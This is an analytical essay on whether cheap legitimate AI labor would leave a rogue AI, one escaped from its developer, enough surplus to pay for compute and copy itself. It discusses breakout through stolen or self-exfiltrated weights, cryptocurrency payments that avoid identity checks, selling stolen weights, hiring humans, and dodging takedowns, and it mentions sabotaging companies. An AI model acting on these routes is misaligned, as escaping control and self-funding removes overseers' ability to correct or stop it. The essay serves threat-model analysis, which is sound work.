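# Whether abundant legitimate AI labor would leave a rogue AI little to earn

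## What a rogue AI would have to earn

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of any person or organization. Researchers usually discuss such systems under the heading "loss of control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says loss of control could involve "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources". To support itself by earning, a rogue AI would have to sell its work in a market full of legitimate AI labor, meaning work by AI systems that their owners run and sell with permission, whether or not those systems are well aligned.

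The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system as misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. To go rogue, a misaligned system must also run somewhere its developer cannot reach. Anyone who has suitable hardware and a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. A thief might steal the weights, or the model might copy them off its developer's servers itself. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download them.

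Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted to know what an AI system could do once it was loose. Their paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, therefore leaves escape out of its definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation". To meet it, a system has to make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", and turn the money into more computing power. It also has to install itself on new machines, improve itself there, and notice when a strategy fails and try another.

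Money comes first on that list because a model runs only while somebody pays for its hardware. The chips, power and hosting it needs are called compute, which sellers usually price per GPU-hour, meaning one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large models. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) explains that more compute would let a system run many copies, run them faster, or train new AI systems. Money could also hire people for physical work, including some willing to do illegal things. A system of roughly human ability would have the greatest need for compute and hired help. A vastly more capable one might invent ways to do without them, but Carlsmith points out that outperforming the best individual worker is not the same as outperforming the best organizations, which will have AI systems of their own.

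Carlsmith gives four ways for a rogue AI to get money: stealing, investing, selling products and services, and gaining influence over wealthy actors. Selling remote work seems the most obvious, because client and worker never meet, the work is exchanged as files, and AI companies already train their models to do programming and research. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that support themselves without human help, notes that they could be paid without a bank. Whoever holds the cryptographic keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, with no proof of identity, and some sellers of model access and cloud servers accept cryptocurrency. One website, RentaHuman, already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The agents analyzed in the paper keep to goals their developers set, so they are not quite rogue AIs, but a rogue AI would have the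 same expenses.

Cryptocurrency is also easy to exchange for other resources, which is why *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) treats the ability to acquire it as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources in general. But as of February 2026, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to open a cloud account, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

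### Paying the rent

The simplest version of the worry appeared on an AI safety forum in 2024. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, an AI that reliably earns more than that, around the clock and with no human help, can pay for its own chip and put the rest toward another. A copy of the AI on the new chip earns at the same rate, both save, and the number of copies grows exponentially. The post predicted that the number would level off at some point, but that the AI would then be something like an endemic virus, able to spread again from any surviving copy.

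A dollar was a round number, though not a silly one. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax, which reports running its M2.5 model as an agent for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. They also warn that the software that turns models into agents can be very expensive to run, because it makes the model read and write so much text. To make the comparison precise they write the break-even condition as

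$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. If the condition holds, the agent can keep running without a sponsor.

C_op is the sum of five costs. C_inf is the cost of inference, meaning running the model itself, paid for either as GPU time or as a fee per unit of text. C_tool covers outside tools and paid access to other companies' models. C_cloud is the rent on the servers and storage where the agent keeps its files and does its work. C_tx covers fees on cryptocurrency transactions. C_retry is the cost of compute used on failed attempts, which leave the agent with nothing to sell. A rogue AI would probably have other expenses that the formula leaves out, such as paying a person to open an account for it or setting up again after a host removes it.

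### Going broke, getting by and saving

People who argue about rogue AI often slide between three outcomes that the inequality keeps apart.

An agent whose expected revenue falls short of its costs can keep running until its starting funds run out. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that an agent on the platform iLands emailed a Cambridge philosopher in September 2026 to ask for small paid jobs, and estimated that its funds would last about two and a half months. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post about money-making agents, raises the possibility that people who want an agent's side effects, such as disinformation, may also top up its wallet. The agent would then have a sponsor again, and probably instructions to follow.

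An agent that breaks even pays its bills and has nothing left over. Revenue from odd jobs arrives unevenly, so Qu and colleagues have their agent hold reserves against bad luck and failures. An agent that only matches its costs on average will eventually hit a run of bad weeks that its reserve cannot cover.

The agent can accumulate anything only if it has a surplus, meaning that its work as a whole earns more than it costs. Qu and colleagues have the agent buy a new machine and start a copy once its capital passes a "replication budget". The builders of Automaton, an experiment described in Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, gave their agent the same rule. In the short fiction *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, one agent finishes jobs cheaply, saves and pays for descendants, while another takes on work that is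 too hard for it, runs out of money and stops.

How fast a rogue AI can copy itself depends on how much its earnings exceed its costs. Suppose an AI pays $1 an hour for its chip and earns $1.50, and starting a copy costs $720, the price of a month on one chip. It saves that sum in 60 days. If every copy does the same, the population doubles every 60 days and reaches 64 within a year. If the AI earns only $1.05 an hour, it still meets the break-even condition, but it needs 600 days to save for its first copy.

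Those sums assume that nobody interferes. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies persists only if new ones start faster than hosts, platforms or police take old ones down. Suppose each copy lasts 90 days on average. Spread over that time, replacing it costs $8 a day, or about 33 cents for every hour it runs, on top of its ordinary bills. The AI that clears 50 cents an hour can cover this and still grow, but more slowly. The one that clears 5 cents can't, so its copies die out even though each one earns more than its ordinary bills. The more effort people put into finding rogue copies, the larger the surplus rogue AIs need to maintain their numbers.

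The argument that cheap legitimate labor would erode a rogue AI's income mainly concerns its surplus, the money left after it covers its running costs. The argument does not need to show that a rogue AI would go broke, which would be harder because, as Qu and colleagues observe, an agent need not be profitable in general or all the time. It could support itself with one narrow line of work, or run only when work pays. Such an AI might be a nuisance for years, but it would have little money to hire people or train a successor.

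### What a price leaves over

How much surplus an AI can build up depends on the price of each piece of work. For example, a woman who owns a van and moves furniture on Saturdays might charge $100 for a move and spend $20 on fuel and parking. Her margin, the price minus everything she spent to do the job, is $80. The $20 is her marginal cost, the extra spending that one more move causes. The van's insurance is not part of her marginal cost, because she pays the same premium however many moves she does.

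Now suppose a courier firm would pay her $60, after fuel, for the same hours. That $60 is the opportunity cost of the move, the value of what she gives up by doing it, so she will turn down any move that pays less than $80. If plenty of other van owners have the same fuel bill and the same courier offer, they will undercut one another until a move costs about $80, which is the competitive price. She still takes home $60 for her Saturday, the same as she would have earned from the courier.

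An AI that rents its chips is worse off than the mover. Her $60 pays for time she owns, whereas the AI works on GPU time it has already bought at the going rate. The opportunity cost falls on the chips' owner, who could always rent the same hour to another customer. When chips are scarce, the rental price can therefore be far above what the compute costs to produce, and the AI has to pay that price like any other customer.

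Consider a job, say a small program, for which a human freelancer charges $120. Suppose an AI can do it in 3 GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour rents for $2. The AI's cost is $6. At the human's price it keeps a margin of $114, enough to pay for 57 more GPU-hours, or 19 more jobs of the same size. Lower prices leave much less:

| Price the client pays | Margin on a paid job | Further attempts the margin could fund | Share of attempts that must get paid to break even |
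|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $114 | 19 | 5% |
| $30 | $24 | 4 | 20% |
| $12 | $6 | 1 | 50% |
| $6 | $0 | 0 | 100% |

All of these figures are invented, and they count only the cost of running the model, not tools, servers or transaction fees. The last column shows how often the AI must succeed to cover its compute at each price. At $120 per job, it can fail at 19 out of 20 jobs and still cover its compute. At $12 it has to succeed half the time. At $6 it has to succeed every time, and even then it has nothing left over.

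Carlsmith wrote that how much money such a system could gain depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. The dispute is about the competition. Some argue that once companies sell plenty of AI labor as good as the rogue AI's own, the price of the $120 job falls to about $6, and the rogue AI can earn little or nothing beyond its costs. Critics reply that some lawful work might still pay well above the cost of compute, that crime and stolen compute might escape the competition altogether, and that a rogue AI might make its money before the price falls.

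## The case that competition would remove the margin

One respondent to the 2024 forum post about an AI that pays $1 an hour for its chip accepted most of the post but came to a different conclusion. If an AI can earn enough to pay for its chip, the respondent argued, it can presumably earn a bit more, and a human owner would happily keep the difference. On this argument, people will be running the same kind of AI as a business before any AI supports itself in the wild.

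The reply also sketched how such a business would grow. Somebody sells an AI service, makes a profit and rents more servers. The company collects data on what its AI does and what customers pay for, and uses the data to train the AI to earn more. Setting up servers is a chore, so the company hands that to the AI too, which is soon renting machines and starting copies of itself. By then it does nearly everything in METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, except that the company's staff can still shut down a copy that misbehaves. (The author of the reply found this alarming in its own way, because nobody would ever reach an obvious point at which to stop.)

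An AI working for a company needs fewer abilities than a rogue AI. A person at the company can open the bank account, pass the identity check, sign the contract and step in when the AI gets stuck, whereas a rogue AI has to manage all of this alone. AI should therefore be able to earn money for an owner some time before it can earn a living by itself.

Competition pushes the price of AI work toward the cost of the chips because companies can add AI workers easily. An AI can write the $120 program in 3 GPU-hours at $2 each, so a company that sells it for $120 clears $114. The company then rents more chips and writes more programs, and a rival does the same and charges $100. The woman with the van couldn't expand this way because she has only one Saturday a week, but a company can copy an AI worker in the time it takes to load the weights onto another machine. As long as a program sells for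 more than the chips cost, somebody will rent another chip. Each added chip puts more programs on the market, which lowers their price, and the added demand for chips raises the rent. The expansion stops when a program sells for exactly what 3 GPU-hours cost at the new rent.

### The price of work an AI can do

Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, derives the same result formally in *We Won’t be Missed*. The paper studies what happens to human wages once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, is available. It does not discuss rogue AI, but its result applies to anyone who sells work that an AI can do.

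He starts with an equation for how much of each type of work gets done:

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{1}{\alpha(\omega)}\,Q(\omega)$$

ω stands for a type of work, such as writing small programs. X is the amount of that work the economy completes, L is the amount people do, and Q is the compute used for it. α is the compute an AI needs for one unit of the work. For the program, α is 3 GPU-hours, so 300 GPU-hours produce 100 programs. The plus sign means that a program is worth the same to the buyer whether a person or an AI wrote it.

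Now let p be the price of one unit of the work and r the rental price of one unit of compute. A GPU-hour spent on the work yields 1/α units, which sell for p/α. If that is more than the GPU-hour could earn doing something else, owners of chips will move them over, more of the work will get done, and its price will fall. If it is less, chips will leave and the price will rise. The movement stops when a GPU-hour earns the same in every line of work that AI does, and that common return is the rent. So p/α = r, or

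$$p = \alpha r$$

The program costs $6 at $2 a GPU-hour. Restrepo uses A for the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of compute. In his competitive market, A is also the price of compute, and it settles at a constant in the long run.

A person who writes one program saves the economy 3 GPU-hours, so at $2 per GPU-hour her pay for it also tends to $6. If it takes her four hours, she makes $1.50 an hour. She would do better to switch to whichever of her skills an AI would need the most compute to imitate. If she can spend those four hours on a negotiation that would take an AI 60 GPU-hours, she earns $120, or $30 an hour. Restrepo calls this largest amount of compute her skill's compute-equivalent, and wages tend to A times that amount. Some work may still be done only by people, but it pays less than αr, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

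A rogue AI with the same α as everyone else can now work out its income. It rents Q GPU-hours and pays rQ. It turns them into Q/α units of work and sells each one for αr:

$$\text{revenue} = \frac{Q}{\alpha} \times \alpha r = rQ$$

The rogue AI's revenue equals its compute bill. Choosing harder work doesn't help, because that work sells for more but uses proportionally more compute. It would also lose money on the work that people still do, which pays less than the compute would cost.

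A competitive price would also have to cover a seller's other operating costs, or ordinary sellers would leave the market. A rogue AI with ordinary costs would therefore only break even and have nothing left to put toward another copy of itself.

The money that AI labor brings in goes to the owners of compute. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, output in Restrepo's model becomes, in the simplest case,

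$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

where H(s) is the number of people with skill s and CEU(s) is that skill's compute-equivalent. Human labor counts as a fixed stock of extra compute. Q keeps growing, so the share of income that goes to compute approaches 100 percent. People still earn wages, but almost all the growth belongs to whoever owns the chips.

### Which of the assumptions a rogue AI would need to fail

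Restrepo assumes that with enough compute an AI could do any kind of work, so that α is finite everywhere. That is false today, and people may doubt that it will ever be true of care or therapy. (He replies that enough compute might make up for the missing human touch, though perhaps at a price nobody would pay.) The argument about rogue AI needs a much weaker assumption, because a rogue AI can only sell work that it can do, and α is already finite for that work. The argument depends on whether companies sell AI labor as good as the rogue AI's own. If the rogue AI could do something that no AI on the market could, it would have a margin until somebody caught up.

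He also assumes that compute grows without limit. He cites estimates that all the computers in the economy can perform about 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18, so the world's computers would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The estimate of world capacity comes from a 2023 source, manufacturers have shipped many chips since, and counting operations is a crude way to compare a chip with a brain. Even so, if these figures are roughly right, compute is far from abundant relative to a workforce of billions. But p = αr still holds when compute is scarce. For any work that companies do with AI, the price equals the cost of the compute, and scarcity raises both.

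The argument depends on markets being competitive, which in Restrepo's model means that compute and labor always go where they produce the most and earn exactly the value they add. If that fails, so does p = αr. Today a handful of companies sell the most capable models and can charge a developer markup over the cost of serving them. Many clients also can't judge a piece of work until long after they have paid for it, so they pay extra for a seller they trust. Disputing the assumption of competition is therefore a better way to argue that a rogue AI would keep a margin on lawful work. Arguing that AI will never be able to do everything would add little.

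### Other paths for wages

Restrepo's model is one of several, and economists disagree about what AI will do to human pay. That disagreement is weaker evidence than it may seem that a rogue AI could earn much.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them and assume that machines can do harder tasks over time. If human tasks have some maximum difficulty, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. In their simulations, that happens as the economy approaches full automation, which they put 20 years away in one scenario and five in another. Wages can also fall before then if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds up capital, because the remaining human tasks are too few to keep labor scarce. But if enough very hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

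In that happier scenario, though, wages rise because people can do things that machines can't. Unless a rogue AI is well ahead of the AI that companies sell, it can't do the well-paid tasks either. It would also be excluded from what Korinek and Suh call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even after machines could do them.

Matthew Barnett reaches low wages by another path in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He begins with a standard formula in which output depends on labor L, capital K and the level of technology A (a different A from Restrepo's):

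$$Y = A L^a K^b \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{wage} = aAL^{a-1}K^b$$

Since a is less than 1, the wage falls when L grows and nothing else does. AI that can replace workers amounts to an enormous increase in L. If a is two thirds and the number of workers, human and artificial, rises a hundredfold while the stock of railways and factories stays the same, the wage drops to about a fifth of its earlier level. In practice AI would also help build factories and speed up research, so Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years. In the long run he expects technological progress to slow and land and energy to run short. The lowest possible wage would then be the cost of running an AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred.

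In Barnett's account the scarce input is land or factories, and in Restrepo's it is compute. In both, the income goes to whoever owns the scarce input, so little would go to an AI that owns nothing and sells its labor.

### Cheap work or expensive compute

Competition can close the gap between the program's price and its cost in two ways. The program's price can fall from $120 to $6 while a GPU-hour stays at $2. Or, if chips are scarce enough, companies can bid up the price of a GPU-hour. A company that clears $114 on every 3 GPU-hours would gladly pay $3, or even $10, for another hour. The bidding stops at $40, when the 3 hours needed to make the program cost the full $120. The table also includes a case in between, and in it a chip owner spends $1.50 to supply each GPU-hour. As before, all the figures are invented.

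| | Before competition | Work gets cheap | In between | Compute gets expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the program | $120 | $6 | $30 | $120 |
| Rent for a GPU-hour | $2 | $2 | $10 | $40 |
| Margin of an AI that rents its chips | $114 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Chip owner's gain on the 3 GPU-hours | $1.50 | $1.50 | $25.50 | $115.50 |

The $114 goes to the client when the price of the work falls, and to the chip owner when the price of compute rises, in which case the client pays as much as ever. An AI that rents its chips gets nothing in any of the last three columns. Evidence that clients still pay a lot for AI work therefore isn't enough to show that a rogue AI could make money from it. One would also need to know what the chips cost.

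Restrepo's two versions of the transition to AGI lead to these two outcomes. In one, compute is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task. Whoever can do the task earns a premium until someone works out how to automate it, and then the price drops at once to the cost of the compute. In the other, the method exists but chips are short, so companies automate a task only when compute has become cheap enough to match the human price. After that, the price falls gradually with the price of compute.

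In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, considers what would happen if a chip equivalent to an H100, a common AI processor, could run an AI as good as a human software engineer. He calculates that, at engineers' current pay, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour. That is 15 times its spot market price when he wrote. A rogue AI of that ability could also earn about $28.50 an hour, but it would spend all of it on renting the chip.

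Patel doubts that ten million extra software engineers would make each one less valuable. Economists generally believe that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because newcomers specialize and invent things, and he sees no clear reason why AI engineers would be different. But immigrants arrive over decades and spend their wages where they settle, whereas ten million copies of an AI could start work as soon as there were chips for them, and their earnings would go to the owners of the chips. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the price of engineering might hold up, but weaker evidence that it would.

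Either way, he concludes that as chips become more valuable, low-value uses get priced out, such as the mass production of short AI-generated videos. A rogue AI that can do $5 worth of work an hour couldn't earn enough to rent a chip at $28.50 an hour.

A rogue AI could try to collect rent itself by buying chips. Once rents have risen, however, sellers will charge more for them. A chip that rents for $40 an hour brings in about $350,000 a year if it never stands idle, and nobody will sell it for much less than the rent they expect it to earn, so the buyer pays for the future gain in advance. An AI that bought chips before rents rose would do very well, as would any other early buyer, but it would have to earn the money early. Stealing compute is different, since the thief uses the chip without paying rent or the purchase price.

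### How fast the factories can follow

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why economists who think about AGI talk past each other on this question. They hold two principles, both with a long historical record. The first is that an economy has no fixed amount of work, so when the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do and labor keeps its value. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, factories expand, and the product ends up no more expensive than before and often cheaper.

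AGI is both a worker and a manufactured product. The chips, electricity and robots that run it could stay expensive, as labor has, because there will always be valuable things for it to do, or they could become cheap, as manufactured products have. Byrnes guesses that running a superhuman AI would eventually cost well under $0.10 an hour even at early-2025 prices, based on how much computation a human brain does. An AI that cheap, doing work worth $40 an hour, would give manufacturers a very strong incentive to build more chips.

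He argues that neither principle overrides the other. When chips are expensive, manufacturers race to make more of them, and when chips are cheap, AI workers and their owners race to find new uses for them. The price at any time depends on which side is moving faster. If both keep going, the economy more than doubles every year, which contradicts a third principle of traditional economics, that such growth doesn't happen. He calls this a "trilemma" because nobody can consistently hold all three principles.

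He leaves the winner of the race open in the essay, but in the discussion below it he sides with a commenter who expected human labor to lose most of its value. He uses socks as an example. If everyone suddenly wanted four times as many, socks would be expensive for a few weeks or months until factories caught up, and then they would cost about what they do now. Chips should behave the same way but more slowly, since a new chip plant takes years to build. This suggests that compute would be expensive at first and work would be cheap later. Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that compute might earn very high returns during an adjustment period, possibly a long one, and after that no more than any other kind of capital. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, Patel also thinks the high prices would be temporary and would end once robots did much of the work of making chips.

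None of this has been measured, and Byrnes calls his background assumptions, such as free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, "highly dubious". But the sequence is plausible, and if it holds, high rents would be a bigger problem than low wages for a rogue AI looking for work in the next few years.

His trilemma also raises a problem for the claim that the margin is zero. The formula p = αr describes a market that has settled, but a race between two curves never settles, so there might always be margins to earn.

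Competition would leave some profit, but the lasting part would go to the owners of chips rather than the sellers of AI labor. Building more chips takes years, so the owners of existing chips could collect high rents for years. A company might need only a few weeks to put rented chips to work on a newly profitable task, or days if its own agents do the looking. Sellers of AI labor would therefore profit only briefly, from being first to something. A rogue AI that was unusually good at spotting new kinds of work could support itself on those brief profits, which is one reason to expect that some lawful work would still pay.

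### A rogue AI's higher costs

The rogue AI breaks even if it has the same costs as everyone else, but there are good reasons to think its costs would be higher. Suppose it needs 4 GPU-hours to write the program and pays $2.50 an hour, while a company's AI needs 3 and the company pays $2 an hour. The program costs the rogue AI $10. Competition among the companies has brought the price down to $6, so it loses $4 on every program. If chips are scarce and the companies pay $40 an hour, the rogue AI would pay $50 an hour at the same markup. It would then spend $200 to earn $120 and lose $80. In both cases it would need to charge two thirds more than the going price to break even.

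Some of a rogue AI's handicap comes from small-scale hosting. In July 2026, a forum commenter who doubted that AI would soon be supporting itself across the internet gave the example of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. It is so hard to run on one's own hardware that people become briefly famous online for doing it, and it is expensive for anyone without a large company's economies of scale. A big provider spreads the cost by handling many customers' requests together on the same chips and keeping those chips busy all day, which an AI serving only itself can't do.

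A participant in the discussion of the 2024 post made a rough calculation for a model of about 10 terabytes, split across 20 rented servers with eight GPUs each and joined by an ordinary data-center connection. He estimated that the slow connection would hold the chips to perhaps 20 or 25 percent of their capacity. He thought this tolerable, but noted that it would be much worse for some models. Smaller models avoid the problem because they run on one good graphics card, but they do less valuable work.

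A rogue AI can also lose money because its model is out of date. As companies train better models, the compute needed to write a given program falls, and so does the price. If the price halves in a year, the program sells for $3, but a rogue AI still running its original weights spends $10 to write it and now loses $7. It can replace itself with a newer open-weight model, but so can its competitors, and to use anything better it would have to steal the weights or pay the developer. The July comment focuses on this kind of gap, between a small model with no backing and the far larger ones that governments and big companies can pay for, and uses OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, as an example. In 2011, when the competition was crude text generators, GPT-3 could probably have made its owner a millionaire. A business built on it in 2026 would quickly lose to rivals with the same idea and newer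 models.

Lacking a legal identity lowers a rogue AI's income and raises its costs. Clients pay less to an anonymous seller with no reviews and nobody to sue, so the AI may get $5 for a program that a company sells for $6. It may also have to pay people to rent servers or hold accounts in their names. If it is being hunted, it has to pay to replace copies that are shut down. If each new copy needs a month's rent to get started, which is $1,800 for a chip rented at $2.50 an hour, and lasts 90 days, replacements add $3.33 to the cost of a 4-hour program. That raises the loss at the $6 price from $4 to $7.33.

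People disagree about how much those hunting a rogue AI could hinder it. Another reply to the 2024 post argued that rogue AIs would spend their time dodging detection while trying to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with a small fraction of their compute. Once they spent large sums, they would have to fool the police as well, and the more copies they ran, the easier they would be to find. If that is right, a rogue AI's costs per program rise as it grows. Others in the thread doubted that anyone could cut it off so easily. Buyers can get GPUs with hardly any identity checks in many places, and an AI could recruit people to order them or to set up sham start-ups. One participant thought that shutting rogue AIs down might be quite tough, but said he would be surprised if they could compete with legitimate companies that had many more GPUs, unless something such as regulation or a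 slowdown held the companies back.

An economist might object that inefficient workers usually find jobs anyway, but Barnett points out that the principle behind this, comparative advantage, doesn't determine how well those jobs pay. Under comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by specializing in what they are least bad at. In discussing his trilemma, Byrnes gives the example of Bob, an excellent employee whose roommate Alice is better than him at everything. Bob still has a good career because the economy can use both of them.

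A rogue AI on rented chips is in a worse position than Bob. Nobody can turn an hour of Bob's time into an hour of Alice's, so his time is worth using even when hers is better. But a chip's owner can replace one model with another. A better-run AI could use any chip that the rogue AI is using, and the rent reflects what that AI would pay. The rogue AI might do better with hardware that few others want, such as old gaming cards. Those are cheap, but anyone with the same small model can rent them too.

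Companies pay taxes and salaries that a rogue AI avoids, which could leave it a margin. Suppose that one employee on $50 an hour watches 25 AI workers. That adds $2 to each AI's hourly cost, or $6 to a program that takes three hours, so the company has to charge $12. The rogue AI, whose costs are $10, would then make $2, provided it could get the full price and nobody shut it down. Careful supervision of legitimate AI would thus leave some room for unsupervised AI to undercut it. Competition would tend to close that gap too, since a company that watches 100 AI workers per employee can undercut one that watches 25. How far it closes depends on how much supervision clients and regulators insist on.

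A rogue AI might keep writing programs even if it loses money on each one, because the sales make its savings last longer. Suppose it has $10,000 and pays $2.50 an hour for one chip. If it earns nothing, the money lasts 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. If it sells a program every four hours for $6, it earns $1.50 an hour, so it loses only $1 an hour and the money lasts nearly 14 months.

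## The case that some lawful work would still pay

If a program costs a rogue AI $10 to write and companies sell the same program for $6, the AI loses $4 on each one. If the price stayed at $15, the AI would make $5, even though it overpays for its chips and uses them badly. Critics of the competition argument think prices could stay high in parts of the lawful economy because developers charge for their models as well as for chips, some sellers have advantages that rivals can't easily copy, and some clients will pay only a person.

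### Paying for the chips but not for the model

Suppose one developer has the best programming model and charges $15 for the usage needed to write one program. That usage costs the developer $6 in compute, so its markup is $9. Companies that sell programs all pay the $15, and competition keeps the price of a program close to that. A rogue AI with its own copy of the weights pays the developer nothing. It spends $10 on compute, sells the program for $15 and keeps $5.

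In Restrepo's notation the price is no longer αr but

$$p = (1+m)\,\alpha r$$

where m is the markup as a share of the compute cost, here 150 percent. If the rogue AI's costs exceed an ordinary company's by a share h, here 67 percent, it earns (m − h)αr on each program. It makes money as long as the developer's markup is bigger than its own handicap.

Since a program takes the rogue AI four GPU-hours, $5 comes to $1.25 an hour. At that rate it can save $1,800, a month's rent for a new copy, in 60 days. If copies last only 90 days, replacing them uses up $3.33 of the $5, and saving for an additional copy takes 180 days. The margin shrinks quickly as the price falls:

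| Price of a program | Developer markup | Rogue AI's margin | Margin after replacing lost copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 150% | $5 | $1.67 |
| $12 | 100% | $2 | −$1.33 |
| $10 | 67% | $0 | −$3.33 |
| $6 | 0% | −$4 | −$7.33 |

The argument applies only to models whose weights are hard to get. Anyone with chips can serve an open-weight model, so competition among hosts keeps its price near the cost of compute. A rogue AI running on open weights would have no markup to undercut, so it would need the weights of a closed model.

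In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) estimated what such a copy might be worth. In their example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to train an AGI called Alice, which uploads a copy of itself to the internet. They describe a story in which Alice then outgrows Alpha because it avoids the alignment tax, the extra cost of keeping an AI safe and under control. They call this story shaky because Alpha would start with between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources.

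They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They write that even with "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", the employee would need 13 years to catch up. One commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that this depends on what the "2x" applies to. Thirteen years is right if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. If the fund earns 5 percent a year and the employee earns 10, catching up takes nearly two centuries. So a rogue AI that relied on saving its profits could stay small for a very long time, even with better margins than everyone else.

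But the employee also knows how the fund trades and could sell that knowledge to a competitor. Xu and Shulman suggest that such a person carries perhaps 10 percent of the fund's value, rather than 0.01 percent. Alice likewise carries its own weights, and a second company, Beta, would pay for them to compete with Alpha.

To estimate how much, Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that a second seller halves the profits, and that Beta captures between 10 and 50 percent of the market. At the low end, half of $1 trillion times 10 percent is $50 billion. At the high end, half of $3 trillion times 50 percent is $750 billion, although they give $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving. Even $50 billion would rent more than two million chips for a year at $2.50 an hour. On these numbers, a rogue AI that wanted money would earn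 far more by selling its weights than by writing programs for $5 apiece.

Xu and Shulman acknowledge that customers' loyalty to Alpha, laws against pirated software and distrust of a rogue AGI could hold Beta back. But Beta might be in a country where Alpha can't do business, or might own robots or chip factories that make Alice more useful.

The commenter Ben Pace argued that a second seller might cut profits by much more than half, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Mark Xu replied that in theory the price should fall to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software, but that he was unsure how this works in practice and had found no data in a brief search. Pace still expected Beta to enter the market. But if his worry is right, Beta would pay much less than the estimate, because its purchase would start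 the price war.

Selling the weights would also ruin the rogue AI's business of writing programs. Once Beta offers Alice's work too, the price of a program starts to drop from $15 toward $6, and at $10 the rogue AI no longer earns anything. A second buyer would pay less than the first, since it would face two competitors. The rogue AI would have trouble collecting, because a buyer who already has the file has little reason to finish paying, and no court would help an escaped AI recover the debt. If the AI asked for the money in advance, Beta would have to trust an anonymous seller with billions of dollars. Beta would also be buying an AI that had just broken away from its previous owner, so it might have to pay the alignment tax that Alice had escaped.

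Xu and Shulman's argument that Alice would be valuable raises another problem. They quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who reasons that if someone can raise a sum to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a merely world-changing AGI, and collected six months of huge profits. Xu and Shulman conclude that investors would bid up the price of researchers and hardware until training a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. If Christiano is right, though, somebody would already be selling the model from six months earlier, and Beta would pay only for the difference between that model and Alice. A client who wants a small program might be happy with the older model. Alice's earnings would therefore depend as much on how fast rivals catch up as on how much the leader charges.

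A company that sold its newest model for only the price of the compute would never recover the cost of training it, and investors would stop funding the next one. So markups over the price of compute will probably last on the newest models as long as developers compete to build better ones, but each model will lose its markup as newer ones replace it. By the time developers have replaced the rogue AI's model twice, several companies may be selling something as good for little more than the price of the compute.

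Some commenters rejected the comparison of resources. Donald Hobson argued that an AI need not grow slowly by reinvesting, because it could sabotage companies or quietly divert their money. Daniel Kokotajlo added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate, and that even unlimited spending might not fix this. These are mostly ways for an AI to win without selling anything, but Kokotajlo's point also affects prices. An uncooperative Alice would be more expensive to supervise, and an unsupervised AI can undercut a company because it avoids that expense.

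An agent that uses a company's model through an API, a paid connection to the developer's servers, gains nothing from any of this. It pays the same $15 as everyone else for the model use that goes into a program, so its costs already include the markup. If the program sells for $15, the agent has nothing left for tools or failed jobs. The developer can also close its account. Among the agents described in reports of AI systems covering their own costs, those that call commercial models are in this position.

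### Advantages that competitors can't copy

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson responds to a paper on the risk that people will gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work, culture and governments. Davidson thinks people would keep most of the money, partly because competition might push any wages AIs earned down to subsistence, as more compute can be made quickly. He calls this process Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until people earn barely enough to live on.

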